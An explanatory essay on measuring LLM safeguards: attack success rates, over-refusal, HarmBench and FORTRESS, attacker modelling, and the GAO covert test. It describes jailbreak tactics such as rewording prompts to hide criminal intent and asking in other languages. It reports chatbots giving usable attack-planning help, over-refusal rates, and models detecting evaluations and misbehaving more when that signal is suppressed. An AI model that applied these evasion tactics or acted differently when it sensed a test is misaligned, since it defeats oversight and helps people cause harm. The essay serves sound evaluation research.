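# Testing the safeguards of language models with expert-written prompts and with automated prompts

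## What a safeguard test measures and who can write it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write about nearly anything, including poisons, malware and other subjects where a good answer might help someone do serious harm. Developers respond with safeguards: they train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model returns, and monitor accounts. A safeguard test checks whether these measures work. The tester sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how many of the answers are harmful. Developers, outside auditors and government bodies run such tests both before and after release.

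The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the British government's AI testing body, sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep out people who would seek such help, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. A test made of prompts mostly measures system safeguards. If the developer has given the tester a special account and promised not to close it, the result doesn't show whether an ordinary user would have lost access after the fifth attempt.

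### From prompt to rate

To test a model's safeguards, someone writes a risky prompt, meaning a request that a well-guarded model should refuse or answer only in a safe way. The prompt goes to the model, along with any filters that surround it, and a judge, either a person or software, decides whether the answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. The word "attack" comes from red-teaming, the practice of searching for failures by acting as an adversary would.

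Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a response R and the prompt P behind it and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. Over N attempts:

ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(R_N; P_N)] ÷ N

The rate depends on the prompts, the system and the judge, so it can change even when the model does not. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over the same 520 answers from Meta's Llama 3. The rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another.

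ASR alone has an obvious loophole, which is that a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Testers close it by also sending harmless prompts, preferably ones that look a bit alarming. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, a survey of the field, give the example of a programmer who wants to know how to "kill" a Python process. (They call the failure "overkill"; over-refusal is the plainer term.)

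over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ harmless prompts sent

Some prompt sets include this check. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), expert red-teamers wrote the risky prompts, and each is paired with a harmless prompt that has similar keywords or subject matter.

A made-up test has ten prompts, five risky and five harmless. The model gives a harmful answer to one risky prompt and refuses two harmless ones, so its ASR is 1/5, or 20%, and its over-refusal rate is 2/5, or 40%. The developer then tightens a filter, which lowers the ASR to 0% and raises the over-refusal rate to 80%. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the system is for, but it would look like a clear improvement in a report that gave only the ASR.

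The ASR also depends on what counts as an attempt. Models usually answer with some randomness, so a tester may send the same prompt many times. Suppose the tester sends each of the five risky prompts ten times, and four of the fifty answers are harmful, spread over three prompts. If each answer counts as an attempt, the ASR is 4/50, or 8%. If each prompt counts as one attempt, which succeeds when any of its answers is harmful, the ASR is 3/5, or 60%. People publish both kinds of figure as the ASR.

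This has made real comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The software drew 392 answers to each prompt for the new method and selected the most promising, but the older method got only one answer per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore very weak evidence that the new method was better.

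### History, 2022 to 2024

Early red-teaming of chatbots relied on people. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to get Anthropic's models to behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. This produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of them from roughly 50 workers. In the same year Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the human writers with a language model. The model, at DeepMind, wrote half a million opening questions, a chatbot built on the same model replied, and a trained classifier marked 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. When the team trained the question-writer to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but the model mostly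 repeated one approach that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

By 2024 there were many automated attacks but no good way to compare them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers and offered a standard one. Many other standard test sets have appeared since. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers weapons and hacking requests, found that some systems withstood the widely available jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) in its tests, while others had numerous weaknesses.

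### How HarmBench works

HarmBench starts from 510 "behaviours", short descriptions of something a model should not do. The researchers summarised the usage policies of four AI companies and then wrote the behaviours by hand, dropping or changing those that many people would want for innocent reasons. The final list has 200 standard text requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, 100 "contextual" requests that come with a supporting passage of text, and 110 that come with an image.

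Many of the "dangerous" questions in older sets have answers on the open web, a weakness that the contextual requests address. One of the researchers sampled 20 behaviours from each of several sets and searched Google for answers. The researcher found them for half of the sample from AdvBench, a popular older set, and for none of the sample from HarmBench's contextual behaviours. The difference is large, although one person's search of 20 behaviours per set is a small check.

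A test run has three stages:

1. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The simplest method just makes the request directly; others rewrite it or search for wording that works.
2. The target model answers each prompt. Random sampling is off, and the length limit is the same for every model. The limit matters more than one would think, since changing it could shift the ASR by up to 30% under older scoring rules.
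3. A classifier, itself a fine-tuned language model, decides whether the answer exhibits the behaviour. Copyright cases go to a separate program that looks for the protected text.

The researchers also set aside 100 behaviours for development and kept 410 for the test, and they forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the 410. Their first run covered 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences. Every attack did poorly against at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. So a model's ASR under one attack method is a poor guide to its ASR under another.

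### Fixed prompts and prompts that react

In a static test, the tester finalizes the prompts before seeing the model, while in an adaptive test each new prompt depends on the model's earlier answers. A single-turn test ends after one prompt and one answer. A multi-turn test continues the conversation, and the harmful material may appear only after several messages.

Whether a test is multi-turn is separate from whether it is adaptive. A scripted five-message conversation is multi-turn but static. A tester can also rewrite one prompt after each refusal and start a new conversation every time, which is adaptive even though each conversation has only one turn. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, call this the iterative attack and class it as a multi-turn attack, so a reader who sees "multi-turn" in a report should check whether it means several turns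 in one conversation or a series of single-turn attempts.

A static test can be repeated with the same prompts on a competitor's model or next year's version, so the two rates are at least based on the same requests. But developers can train on the published prompts, or on others much like them. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that good scores on such sets may then give a false sense of security. They instead train a small model to write attacks. A target model replies to each attack, a judge model scores the reply, and the small model receives a higher reward for successful attacks.

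Anthropic's researchers found, using fixed prompts, that instructing a model to be helpful, honest and harmless made it noticeably less toxic. In the later crowdworker study, Ganguli and colleagues had people attack the same kind of model live, and saw no discernible difference in the attackers' success between the instructed model and the plain one. They thought the fixed prompts might have been less adversarial. This is what we would expect if fixed prompts miss what a persistent person finds. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the two studies measured somewhat different things on models that are now very old.

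### Who writes, who sends, who grades

In a safeguard test, either people or software can write the prompts, send them, and grade the answers. These three choices are mostly independent, but people often describe a test as "expert-led" or "automated" as if there were only one.

| Test | Who writes | Who sends | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Crowdworkers | The same crowdworkers, in live chat | The same crowdworkers; reviewers re-graded a sample |
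| Perez and colleagues | A language model | Software | A trained classifier |
| Mazeika and colleagues, direct requests | Researchers, by hand | Software | A trained classifier; text matching for copyright |
| Mazeika and colleagues, automated attacks | Researchers write the behaviour, software the final prompt | Software | A trained classifier; text matching for copyright |
| Wan and colleagues, the answers with human labels | An existing set of requests, altered by search software | Software | Eight automated judges and one of the researchers |
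| Padmakumar and colleagues | A model trained to attack | Software | A judge model or detection software |

People wrote the core content of HarmBench, although its subtitle includes "automated red teaming". It is common for people to write the prompts and for software to send and grade them, and machine grading in particular is close to the norm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used a specified classifier, 35 used a language model as judge, and 13 used human annotators (many used more than one method). Some studies also combine expert-written and software-generated prompts. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, used 180 prompt pairs from the expert-written set FORTRESS and 200 software-generated prompts meant to fill gaps in existing sets.

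The sender's expertise matters a great deal in an adaptive test, because the sender decides what each next message will be, but it makes no difference in a static test, where the prompts are written in advance. Writing prompts and grading replies can also require different amounts of knowledge. Anyone can ask for bomb-making instructions, but it takes an expert to tell whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether their workers had the background to judge such replies.

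Human authorship doesn't guarantee variety either. Some of the crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, reused one template for requesting insults with new words swapped in. The DeepMind question-writer did more or less the same with "invisible". But when Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with questions from paid human attackers, 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, against at most 19% of the generated ones. The researchers took this as a sign that the two approaches find different failures.

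### Refusing to help and being unable to help

Capability tests are better than safeguard tests for finding out whether a model has dangerous knowledge. The AI Security Institute runs both. Its capability tests include misuse evaluations, which assess how far AI can help people cause harm, mainly with chemical and biological weapons and with hacking. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still know a great deal about them, and anyone who gets past the refusals gets that knowledge. A weak model may have a high ASR because it agrees to everything, but be fairly harmless because its answers are nonsense.

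HarmBench deals with this by grading whether the model attempts the task. If the request is for a program that secretly records keystrokes, and the model writes one that doesn't run, the attack still counts as a success because the safeguard failed. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to measure safeguards separately from ability.

For the copyright requests, an attack counts as successful only if the answer contains the protected text. The largest models had higher attack success rates than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the smaller models could not reproduce the text. If so, part of their low rate came from poor memorization, which the results table does not distinguish from a working safeguard.

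## Deciding which attacker the prompts should imitate

The people who might misuse a chatbot range from bored teenagers to foreign intelligence services, and a safeguard that stops one of them may barely slow another. HarmBench avoids this problem by starting from a list of forbidden behaviours without specifying who is asking for them. A tester who wants to know whether real misusers would get help has to start with a threat actor (a person or group that would misuse the model) and work out how they would ask.

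### Turning a fraudster into a specification

The attacker's goal, skill, languages, number of turns, patience and other tools cover most of what matters for the prompts. The table gives these six entries for a made-up fraudster who wants scam messages.

| Entry | The fraudster | What it changes in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Messages that persuade strangers to send money | Prompts ask for finished messages; general questions about how scams work drop out |
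| Skill | Knows the scam trade, knows little about AI | Short, casual requests with typing errors; no tricks that take technical knowledge |
| Languages | Types in one language, has victims in several | Some prompts ask in one language for text in another |
| Number of turns | Gets a draft, then wants changes | Conversations of several messages, with the harm often in the later ones |
| Patience | Tries again a few times, then switches to another chatbot | A fixed limit on attempts, such as five per request |
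| Other tools | Bulk-messaging software, a list of phone numbers | Prompts ask only for the text, since the fraudster has the rest |

The attacker's goal is the hardest part to imitate. A courier company might really send a text message about an unpaid delivery fee, and a fraudster asking a model to write one has no reason to mention fraud. The tester therefore has to decide how much of the purpose each prompt reveals. If a prompt reveals none of it, a refusal is arguably a mistake, because someone at the courier company could have typed the same words. The evidence of fraud is then the pattern across the account, such as four hundred near-identical requests in an afternoon, and a set of single prompts can't show whether the developer would notice that pattern. The useful prompts are those in which a careful reader could tell that something is wrong. Each of them needs a harmless counterpart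 that someone at the courier company might write, to test for over-refusal.

Testers who all work in English can easily neglect attackers who use other languages. OpenAI's June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts that produced fake job offers in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The offers promised high pay for trivial online tasks. There is also some evidence that language affects the safeguards. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which never published the results. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers got Meta's Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. This is a reason to test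 other languages, but without a matching figure for English it doesn't show how much weaker the safeguards are in those languages.

Patience can change the result more than any other entry. If each fresh attempt has a 2% chance of producing a usable scam message, independently of the others, a fraudster who makes fifty attempts has about a 64% chance of getting one. One may be enough, since the fraudster can send it to thousands of people. Someone who needs a correct answer at each of twenty steps is much less likely to succeed with the same 2% chance per attempt.

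Other tools can also change who prompts the model. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped people run romance scams and offered Claude as one of its models. The scammers used the bot instead of opening Claude themselves, and the bot's builder had already dealt with the prompting, so a tester who imitated a clumsy typist would be imitating the wrong person. The specification for that case needs to include the builder's skill and patience, and prompts that arrive through software.

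### How misusers really ask

The best public evidence about real misuse comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models and usually closed.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group (2025), in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, looked at how government-backed hackers and propagandists used Gemini. They mostly wanted ordinary help with research, translation, understanding code and drafting text. When they did try to get past the safeguards, they mostly copied jailbreaks that other people had posted, made small changes and failed. By November 2025, the group's *AI Threat Tracker* described attackers who returned after a refusal with an innocent-sounding reason for the request. This is still not very sophisticated, but a test with one attempt per prompt would miss it.

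In November 2025, Anthropic described a far more capable attacker. The company believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done most of the work. Many of the individual requests looked like routine technical jobs, so a judge who read them one at a time might find nothing to object to. A specification for this group would list thousands of machine-sent messages under "number of turns".

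*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes newer cases drawn from industry reporting. In February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign and reportedly got into devices with stolen passwords. In another case, from June, an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products. A test of a single model can miss the risk in the February case, because a service that refuses a step gets a clean score even if another service helps with that step and the attack goes ahead.

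Researchers have also collected prompts from the places where people post them. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on forums, chat servers and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The jailbreaks were longer on average than ordinary prompts, and the users of 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched logs of real chatbot conversations and sorted the tricks they found into about 5,700 groups. Nobody had hired these users to attack anything, so the variety is hard to attribute to instructions given to testers. But many of them were probably curious people seeing what they could get away with, and even those who spent 100 days refining a jailbreak may have just enjoyed it.

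All of these sources are biased because they show only the misuse that somebody detected or that the misuser chose to share. A company can't report on a fraudster whose requests looked like those of a courier company, and it learns little about people who run a downloadable model on their own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish, which favors foreign spies over petty scammers. Forum posts come from people who like an audience, and chat logs come from users who knew that researchers might read their chats.

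Testing a filter with prompts taken from misuse reports can be circular. Suppose a developer's filter catches 300 accounts, and the developer turns their messages into prompts and runs them against the same filter. The filter will score very well, but the developer will learn almost nothing about the accounts it missed, which were the reason for testing. Misuse reports are good for finding goals and habits that a tester would not have thought of, but I wouldn't assume that the proportions in them match those in all misuse.

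### Two tests that imitated an attacker

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in November 2026, describes how investigators posed as ordinary users in spring 2026 and tried to plan terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies did not know about the tests. The two scenarios were a bombing with mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) explains that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose widely used American platforms, then randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO tested each platform once, using the consumer models of the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

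Each of the four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. But each also gave the investigators, in less than 12 hours, information that GAO judged usable for an attack. The investigators used common ways of getting around safeguards, and GAO has kept its prompts secret.

GAO then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and concluded that they were largely viable. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology and cybersecurity audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosive would detonate. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also reports mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers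 and a proposed date on which the expected event was not taking place. Walsh described the two bomb plans as free of hallucinations, but the wrong date seems to have come from one of them. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) counts only two plans with exact dates, and according to Homeland Security News Wire those were the bomb plans.

GAO imitated a patient attacker who was not quite a beginner. According to MeriTalk, the investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the audit did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest, which seems to be the audit's most serious problem. If the investigators supplied the hard parts, a novice with the same chatbot might have made no progress. Anthropic asked whether the chatbots had offered any advantage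 over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms.

Still, one success per platform is enough to show that its safeguards can fail. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

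OpenAI later reran, on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, the requests that had produced 325 of the responses. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives, but GAO did not verify this. Even if the figures are right, the replay used fixed requests and could not adapt to Astra's refusals as a live attacker would. It therefore probably makes Astra look safer than a repeat of the covert test would.

The covert design revealed what the platforms did after answering, which ordinary prompt tests leave out. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* recounts that both platforms in the grid scenario removed information after the investigators had seen it, and that GAO could not tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

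CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, imitated a very different attacker. In tests they published in March 2026, they posed as teenage boys and talked to ten popular chatbots. The supposed boys showed signs of distress, moved on to questions about past violence and then asked about targets and weapons. The 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland, included school shootings and political assassinations. CCDH reported that eight of the ten chatbots were typically willing to help, and that only Claude reliably discouraged the user.

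These personas had little skill and hid almost nothing, so refusing to help them was an easy test. A chatbot that passed has shown only that it can recognise a troubled teenager who announces what he is thinking about. The count of helpful answers also needs some care, because some answers would help an attacker much more than others. Giving the location of a public building to someone who has just talked about violence is bad judgment, but the location is on any map and adds much less to an attack than instructions for a weapon would. CCDH also has an interest in alarming results, which is a reason to read the transcripts before the percentages.

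Claude did best in the test with the teenagers but still gave GAO's investigators usable attack information. The two tests used different questions and possibly different versions of Claude. But a buyer who saw only one test would form a quite different opinion of Claude from a buyer who saw only the other.

### Prompts that incriminate themselves

GAO and CCDH each had a particular attacker in mind. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue that two of the most influential prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, don't resemble what real attackers write at all. They counted the most common words and phrases in the two sets and found many that openly state criminal intent, such as "commit identity theft" or "without getting caught". They claim that even attackers with minimal skill rarely write like this, and that models refuse the prompts because of the wording.

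To test the claim, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reword each prompt to remove the incriminating words but keep the harmful request, then sent both versions to ten models. They also ran StrongREJECT, a set they had not used when designing the method.

| Prompt set | Prompts used | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench, standard requests | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
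| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

(AdvBench has 520 prompts, but Golchin and Wetter first removed the near-duplicates.)

Rewording the prompts also changed the models' ranking, which the averages don't show. With HarmBench's original wording, GPT-4o was one of the two safest models, at 0.5%, and Grok 4 was the worst, at 36%. After the rewording, GPT-4o had the highest rate of all ten models, 89%, while Grok 4 was at 80%.

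How far we can trust these results depends largely on whether the reworded prompts still asked for the same harm. If the rewording had made the requests less harmful, the models would have been right to answer. Golchin and Wetter tried to guard against this by giving the judge a description of the original harmful purpose and asking it to decide whether the answer served that purpose. They also made their conclusion harder to reach by applying a stricter standard to the reworded prompts. An answer to an original prompt counted as a success if it was unsafe, but an answer to a reworded prompt also had to be practical in the real world.

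However, GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged whether the rewording had worked. Three human experts checked a random sample of 100 answers. The judge agreed with their majority view on safety 90% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 82% between pairs of the experts. But most of the answers fell into one category, as Golchin and Wetter acknowledge. The judge called about 88% of the answers to the reworded AdvBench prompts unsafe. If the experts would have called the same share unsafe, a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with them about 88% of the time. The check is therefore weaker than the 90% figure suggests, particularly for spotting harmless answers that the judge had marked as unsafe.

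The paper reproduces two answers, and one of them, about a car-theft network, comes with a commentary on how each part corresponds to real criminal practice. It is unclear how much of the danger was in the answer and how much the commentary added, since a criminology textbook would also correspond to real criminal practice.

The rewording changed more than the incriminating words, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the jump came from removing them. A better experiment would change one thing at a time. It would also put the same incriminating words into harmless requests. If the models refused those too, we would have much stronger evidence that they react to vocabulary.

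The comparison is a bit unfair to HarmBench. Mazeika and colleagues meant its behaviours as inputs to attack methods, so it is unsurprising that an elaborate method does better than sending them unchanged. The criticism applies fully to people who send the unchanged list, get a low success rate and announce that their model is safe.

Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data labelling and custom datasets to AI developers, so a finding that the free prompt sets are bad suits their employer. The result should not be dismissed for that reason, and others can repeat the experiment because the researchers published their instructions and settings. Until someone else does, it would be better not to quote the 87.54% figure so precisely.

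The original prompts also differed in who wrote them. A language model wrote most of the AdvBench prompts, following a few examples from Zou and colleagues (2023), while researchers wrote HarmBench's behaviours by hand. The rate jumped for both, so human authorship does not by itself make a prompt realistic. This is because people who write test prompts need everyone to agree that the model should refuse them, which is why HarmBench's researchers avoided requests with common innocent uses. The easiest way to remove doubt is to state the crime in the prompt, which a sensible criminal would not do.

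Golchin and Wetter assert that real misusers leave out open talk of crime, but they don't measure this. The misuse reports can't show whether it's true, because they cover accounts that were caught, and open talk of crime is one of the things that gets an account caught. Some misusers certainly are careless enough to include it. A sensible tester would keep prompts with and without such talk, label them by the attacker they represent and report the two rates separately.

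### Models that recognise a test

The model may also recognise an unrealistic prompt as a test and behave differently. More than 5,700 papers cite AdvBench, HarmBench and their main offshoots, by Golchin and Wetter's count, so the training data of recent models very likely includes many of these prompts or discussions of them.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test item as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, far better than chance but below the human score of 0.92. The study tested 2025 models, and the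 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, warned that it had become more common for models to make this distinction.

A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested may not act on that knowledge. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document that accompanies a model's release) has some evidence about behaviour. The model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals they associated with this suspicion, misbehaviour rose somewhat in some of the tests. The audit mostly examined the model's own conduct, such as deception, so the result may not carry over to refusals.

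Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, found patterns inside several openly available models that tracked whether a prompt seemed like a test. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed the models' compliance with harmful requests, but the direction of the change depended on the model. A model that classifies a prompt as a test might refuse more because its answer is likely to be graded, or comply more because the request seems to have no real consequences. Testers therefore can't correct for this recognition by assuming that the true attack success rate is always a little higher than the measured one.

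Recognition could also explain part of Golchin and Wetter's jump. The models may have refused the original prompts because the prompts looked like AdvBench, rather than because they contained alarming words. A tester could separate these explanations by writing new prompts with equally alarming words in the style of real users, including the background details and typing errors that test sets usually lack. If the models refused these as often as the originals, the alarming words would be the more likely cause, but if they answered many more of them, familiarity with the test would be a plausible cause.

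## How experts write a test set

Writing a test set by hand takes a small team several weeks. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) describe the whole procedure in *FORTRESS*, including the writers' instructions and wages. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells training data and tests to AI developers. Their test set covers threats to national security and public safety, and its public part has 500 risky prompts, each with a harmless counterpart and a checklist for grading the answers.

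### From laws to categories

The team first has to decide which harms to cover. HarmBench drew on companies' usage policies, while Knight and colleagues started from American and international law. They based their chemical category on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the matching American statute, and their organised-crime category on a United Nations convention and American racketeering law. This gave them ten categories in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons (180 public prompts), political violence and terrorism (132), and criminal and financial activities (188).

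A treaty is harder to dispute than a company's policy, and it doesn't change when the company rewrites its terms of service. But weapons laws mostly forbid conduct, such as making or owning a nerve agent, while a model only produces text. The writers still had to judge which answers would help someone commit the crime, and Knight and colleagues caution that an answer isn't illegal just because its category is based on a law.

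FORTRESS leaves out offensive hacking because its creators could not find an objective threshold for grading it or separate it clearly from defence. The omission is understandable, but much of the material in Google's and Anthropic's misuse reports is about hacking, so a good FORTRESS score is no evidence of how well safeguards work against one of the main kinds of known misuse. The set also uses only unclassified information.

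Dividing the prompts by domain can reveal differences that an overall score hides. FORTRESS scores harmful answers from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 15 on weapons, 44 on crime and 29 overall. A buyer worried about fraud who saw only the overall score would underestimate the risk.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) also starts from laws, industry standards, and some game theory and social psychology. Senior safety researchers write only the seed prompts, and models then adapt these to other settings and industries, whereas FORTRESS's writers composed every final prompt themselves.

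### Choosing and briefing the writers

Scale used a small group of its own red-teamers, many of whom had more than a year of experience. Their degrees included philology, anthropology, comparative literature and criminal justice. One had a medical degree. The group also had experience in cancer research and cybersecurity, and advanced knowledge of explosives.

Each writer received one risk category, a list of known tactics, definitions of harm for that category and some sample checklists. For every entry, the writer had to submit a risky prompt that worked in a single message, a harmless counterpart and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the answer. The writer also recorded the tactic and the model on which the prompt had worked.

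The writers' instructions were to think like attackers and, above all, to be patient, because an attacker only has to succeed once. However, the writers use that patience only in drafting, since the model under test receives only the finished message, with no earlier conversation.

### Drafting against several models

From 24 March to 18 April 2025, the writers tried their drafts on commercial models and revised each draft until a model gave a harmful answer. They had to rotate among different developers' models. OpenAI and Anthropic each accounted for 19.4% of the testing, Google for 21.0%, Meta for 19.8%, and other developers together for 20.4%.

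The rotation matters because choosing prompts that a particular model fails on makes that model look worse than it is. Suppose models A and B are equally safe, and each fails on 10% of a writer's drafts, independently of the other. The writer tries every draft on A and keeps only the ones it fails on. On the finished set, A fails every time and B fails about 10% of the time, so A looks ten times as dangerous.

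If the writer instead collects half of the prompts against A and half against B, both models fail on 55% of the set (half of 100% plus half of 10%). The comparison between them is fair again, but 55% is still much higher than the failure rate on the original drafts. A third model, C, which is just as safe but was never tried by the writer, fails on only 10%. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gaps would be smaller but in the same direction.

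Knight and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to five openly available models that the writers had not used, whose scores followed much the same pattern as the rest. This check is only partly reassuring, because two of the five were Llama models from Meta, and the writers had drafted against other Meta models. The result for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, is more convincing. It had the worst score even though no writer had drafted against it and the selection of prompts should have made it look better than it was.

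### A second reader and a harmless twin

An independent expert then reviewed each prompt to check that it tested for a real risk to national security or public safety. The review should catch prompts that draw alarming but useless answers, which a writer tired after many drafts might accept. It is less likely to catch mistakes that the writer and reviewer share, such as a wrong idea of how arms smugglers talk.

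The writer of a risky prompt also writes a harmless version of it, which keeps the topic but drops the harmful purpose. For example, the risky prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a famous crime, and the harmless one for a historical account of that crime. If a model refuses both, its safeguards are probably reacting to the topic.

Some of the twins look too easy. One in the paper asks for a lab protocol for aspirin, which only an extremely overcautious model would refuse. Of the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested, 17 refused fewer than 5% of the twins. Those models may be well calibrated, or the twins may be too clearly harmless to reveal overcautious refusals. A harder twin would be a request from someone with a legitimate need for information close to what the harmful prompt seeks, such as an emergency planner who asks how to decontaminate people after a chemical attack.

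### Keeping some prompts private

Scale wrote 1,010 risky prompts for *FORTRESS* and published 500 of them, which lets others check and repeat the work. Inspect Evals, a library of tests from the British government, includes *FORTRESS*, so anyone can run it with a short command. Scale kept the other prompts private in case developers train on the published ones.

Evidence from filters, which are models that sort prompts into safe and unsafe, suggests that the danger is real. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of the best filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only about 6 points. If the new prompts were just harder, we would expect a more even drop. Still,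 Qwen3Guard may just be bad at the style of the new prompts, and chat models may behave differently from filters.

A private half is most useful when the tester reports its score separately. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public ones. As of September 2025, Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard gave one risk score per model, and it was unclear which prompts the score covered. The introduction mentioned both public and private prompts, but according to a caption, the scores came from the public ones only.

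The leaderboard scores seem to cover both the public and private halves of the test set. On the leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 refuses 0.49% of harmless prompts. That figure is impossible with 500 prompts if the model saw each one once, because two refusals would give 0.4% and three would give 0.6%. Five refusals out of 1,010 would give almost exactly 0.49%. All 26 models also have slightly lower risk scores on the leaderboard than in the paper, which would make sense if the private prompts are a bit easier.

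Private prompts also become less useful once they have been used, because testing a commercial model requires sending them to the developer's servers. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* therefore allows a model to appear only the first time its maker encounters the prompts. But the FORTRESS leaderboard includes several generations of Claude, so Scale evidently applies this rule loosely.

### The scores in 2025 and since

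The FORTRESS risk score is the average percentage of checklist questions, such as whether the answer gives specific quantities, that the judges answered "yes". It isn't an attack success rate, since an answer can be partly harmful. These are the 2025 results for eight of the 26 models:

| Model | Risk score | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.20 | 7.8% |
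| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 19.57 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.28 | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.30 | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal as 0.06, which must be a slip, since it would be less than one prompt in 500.)

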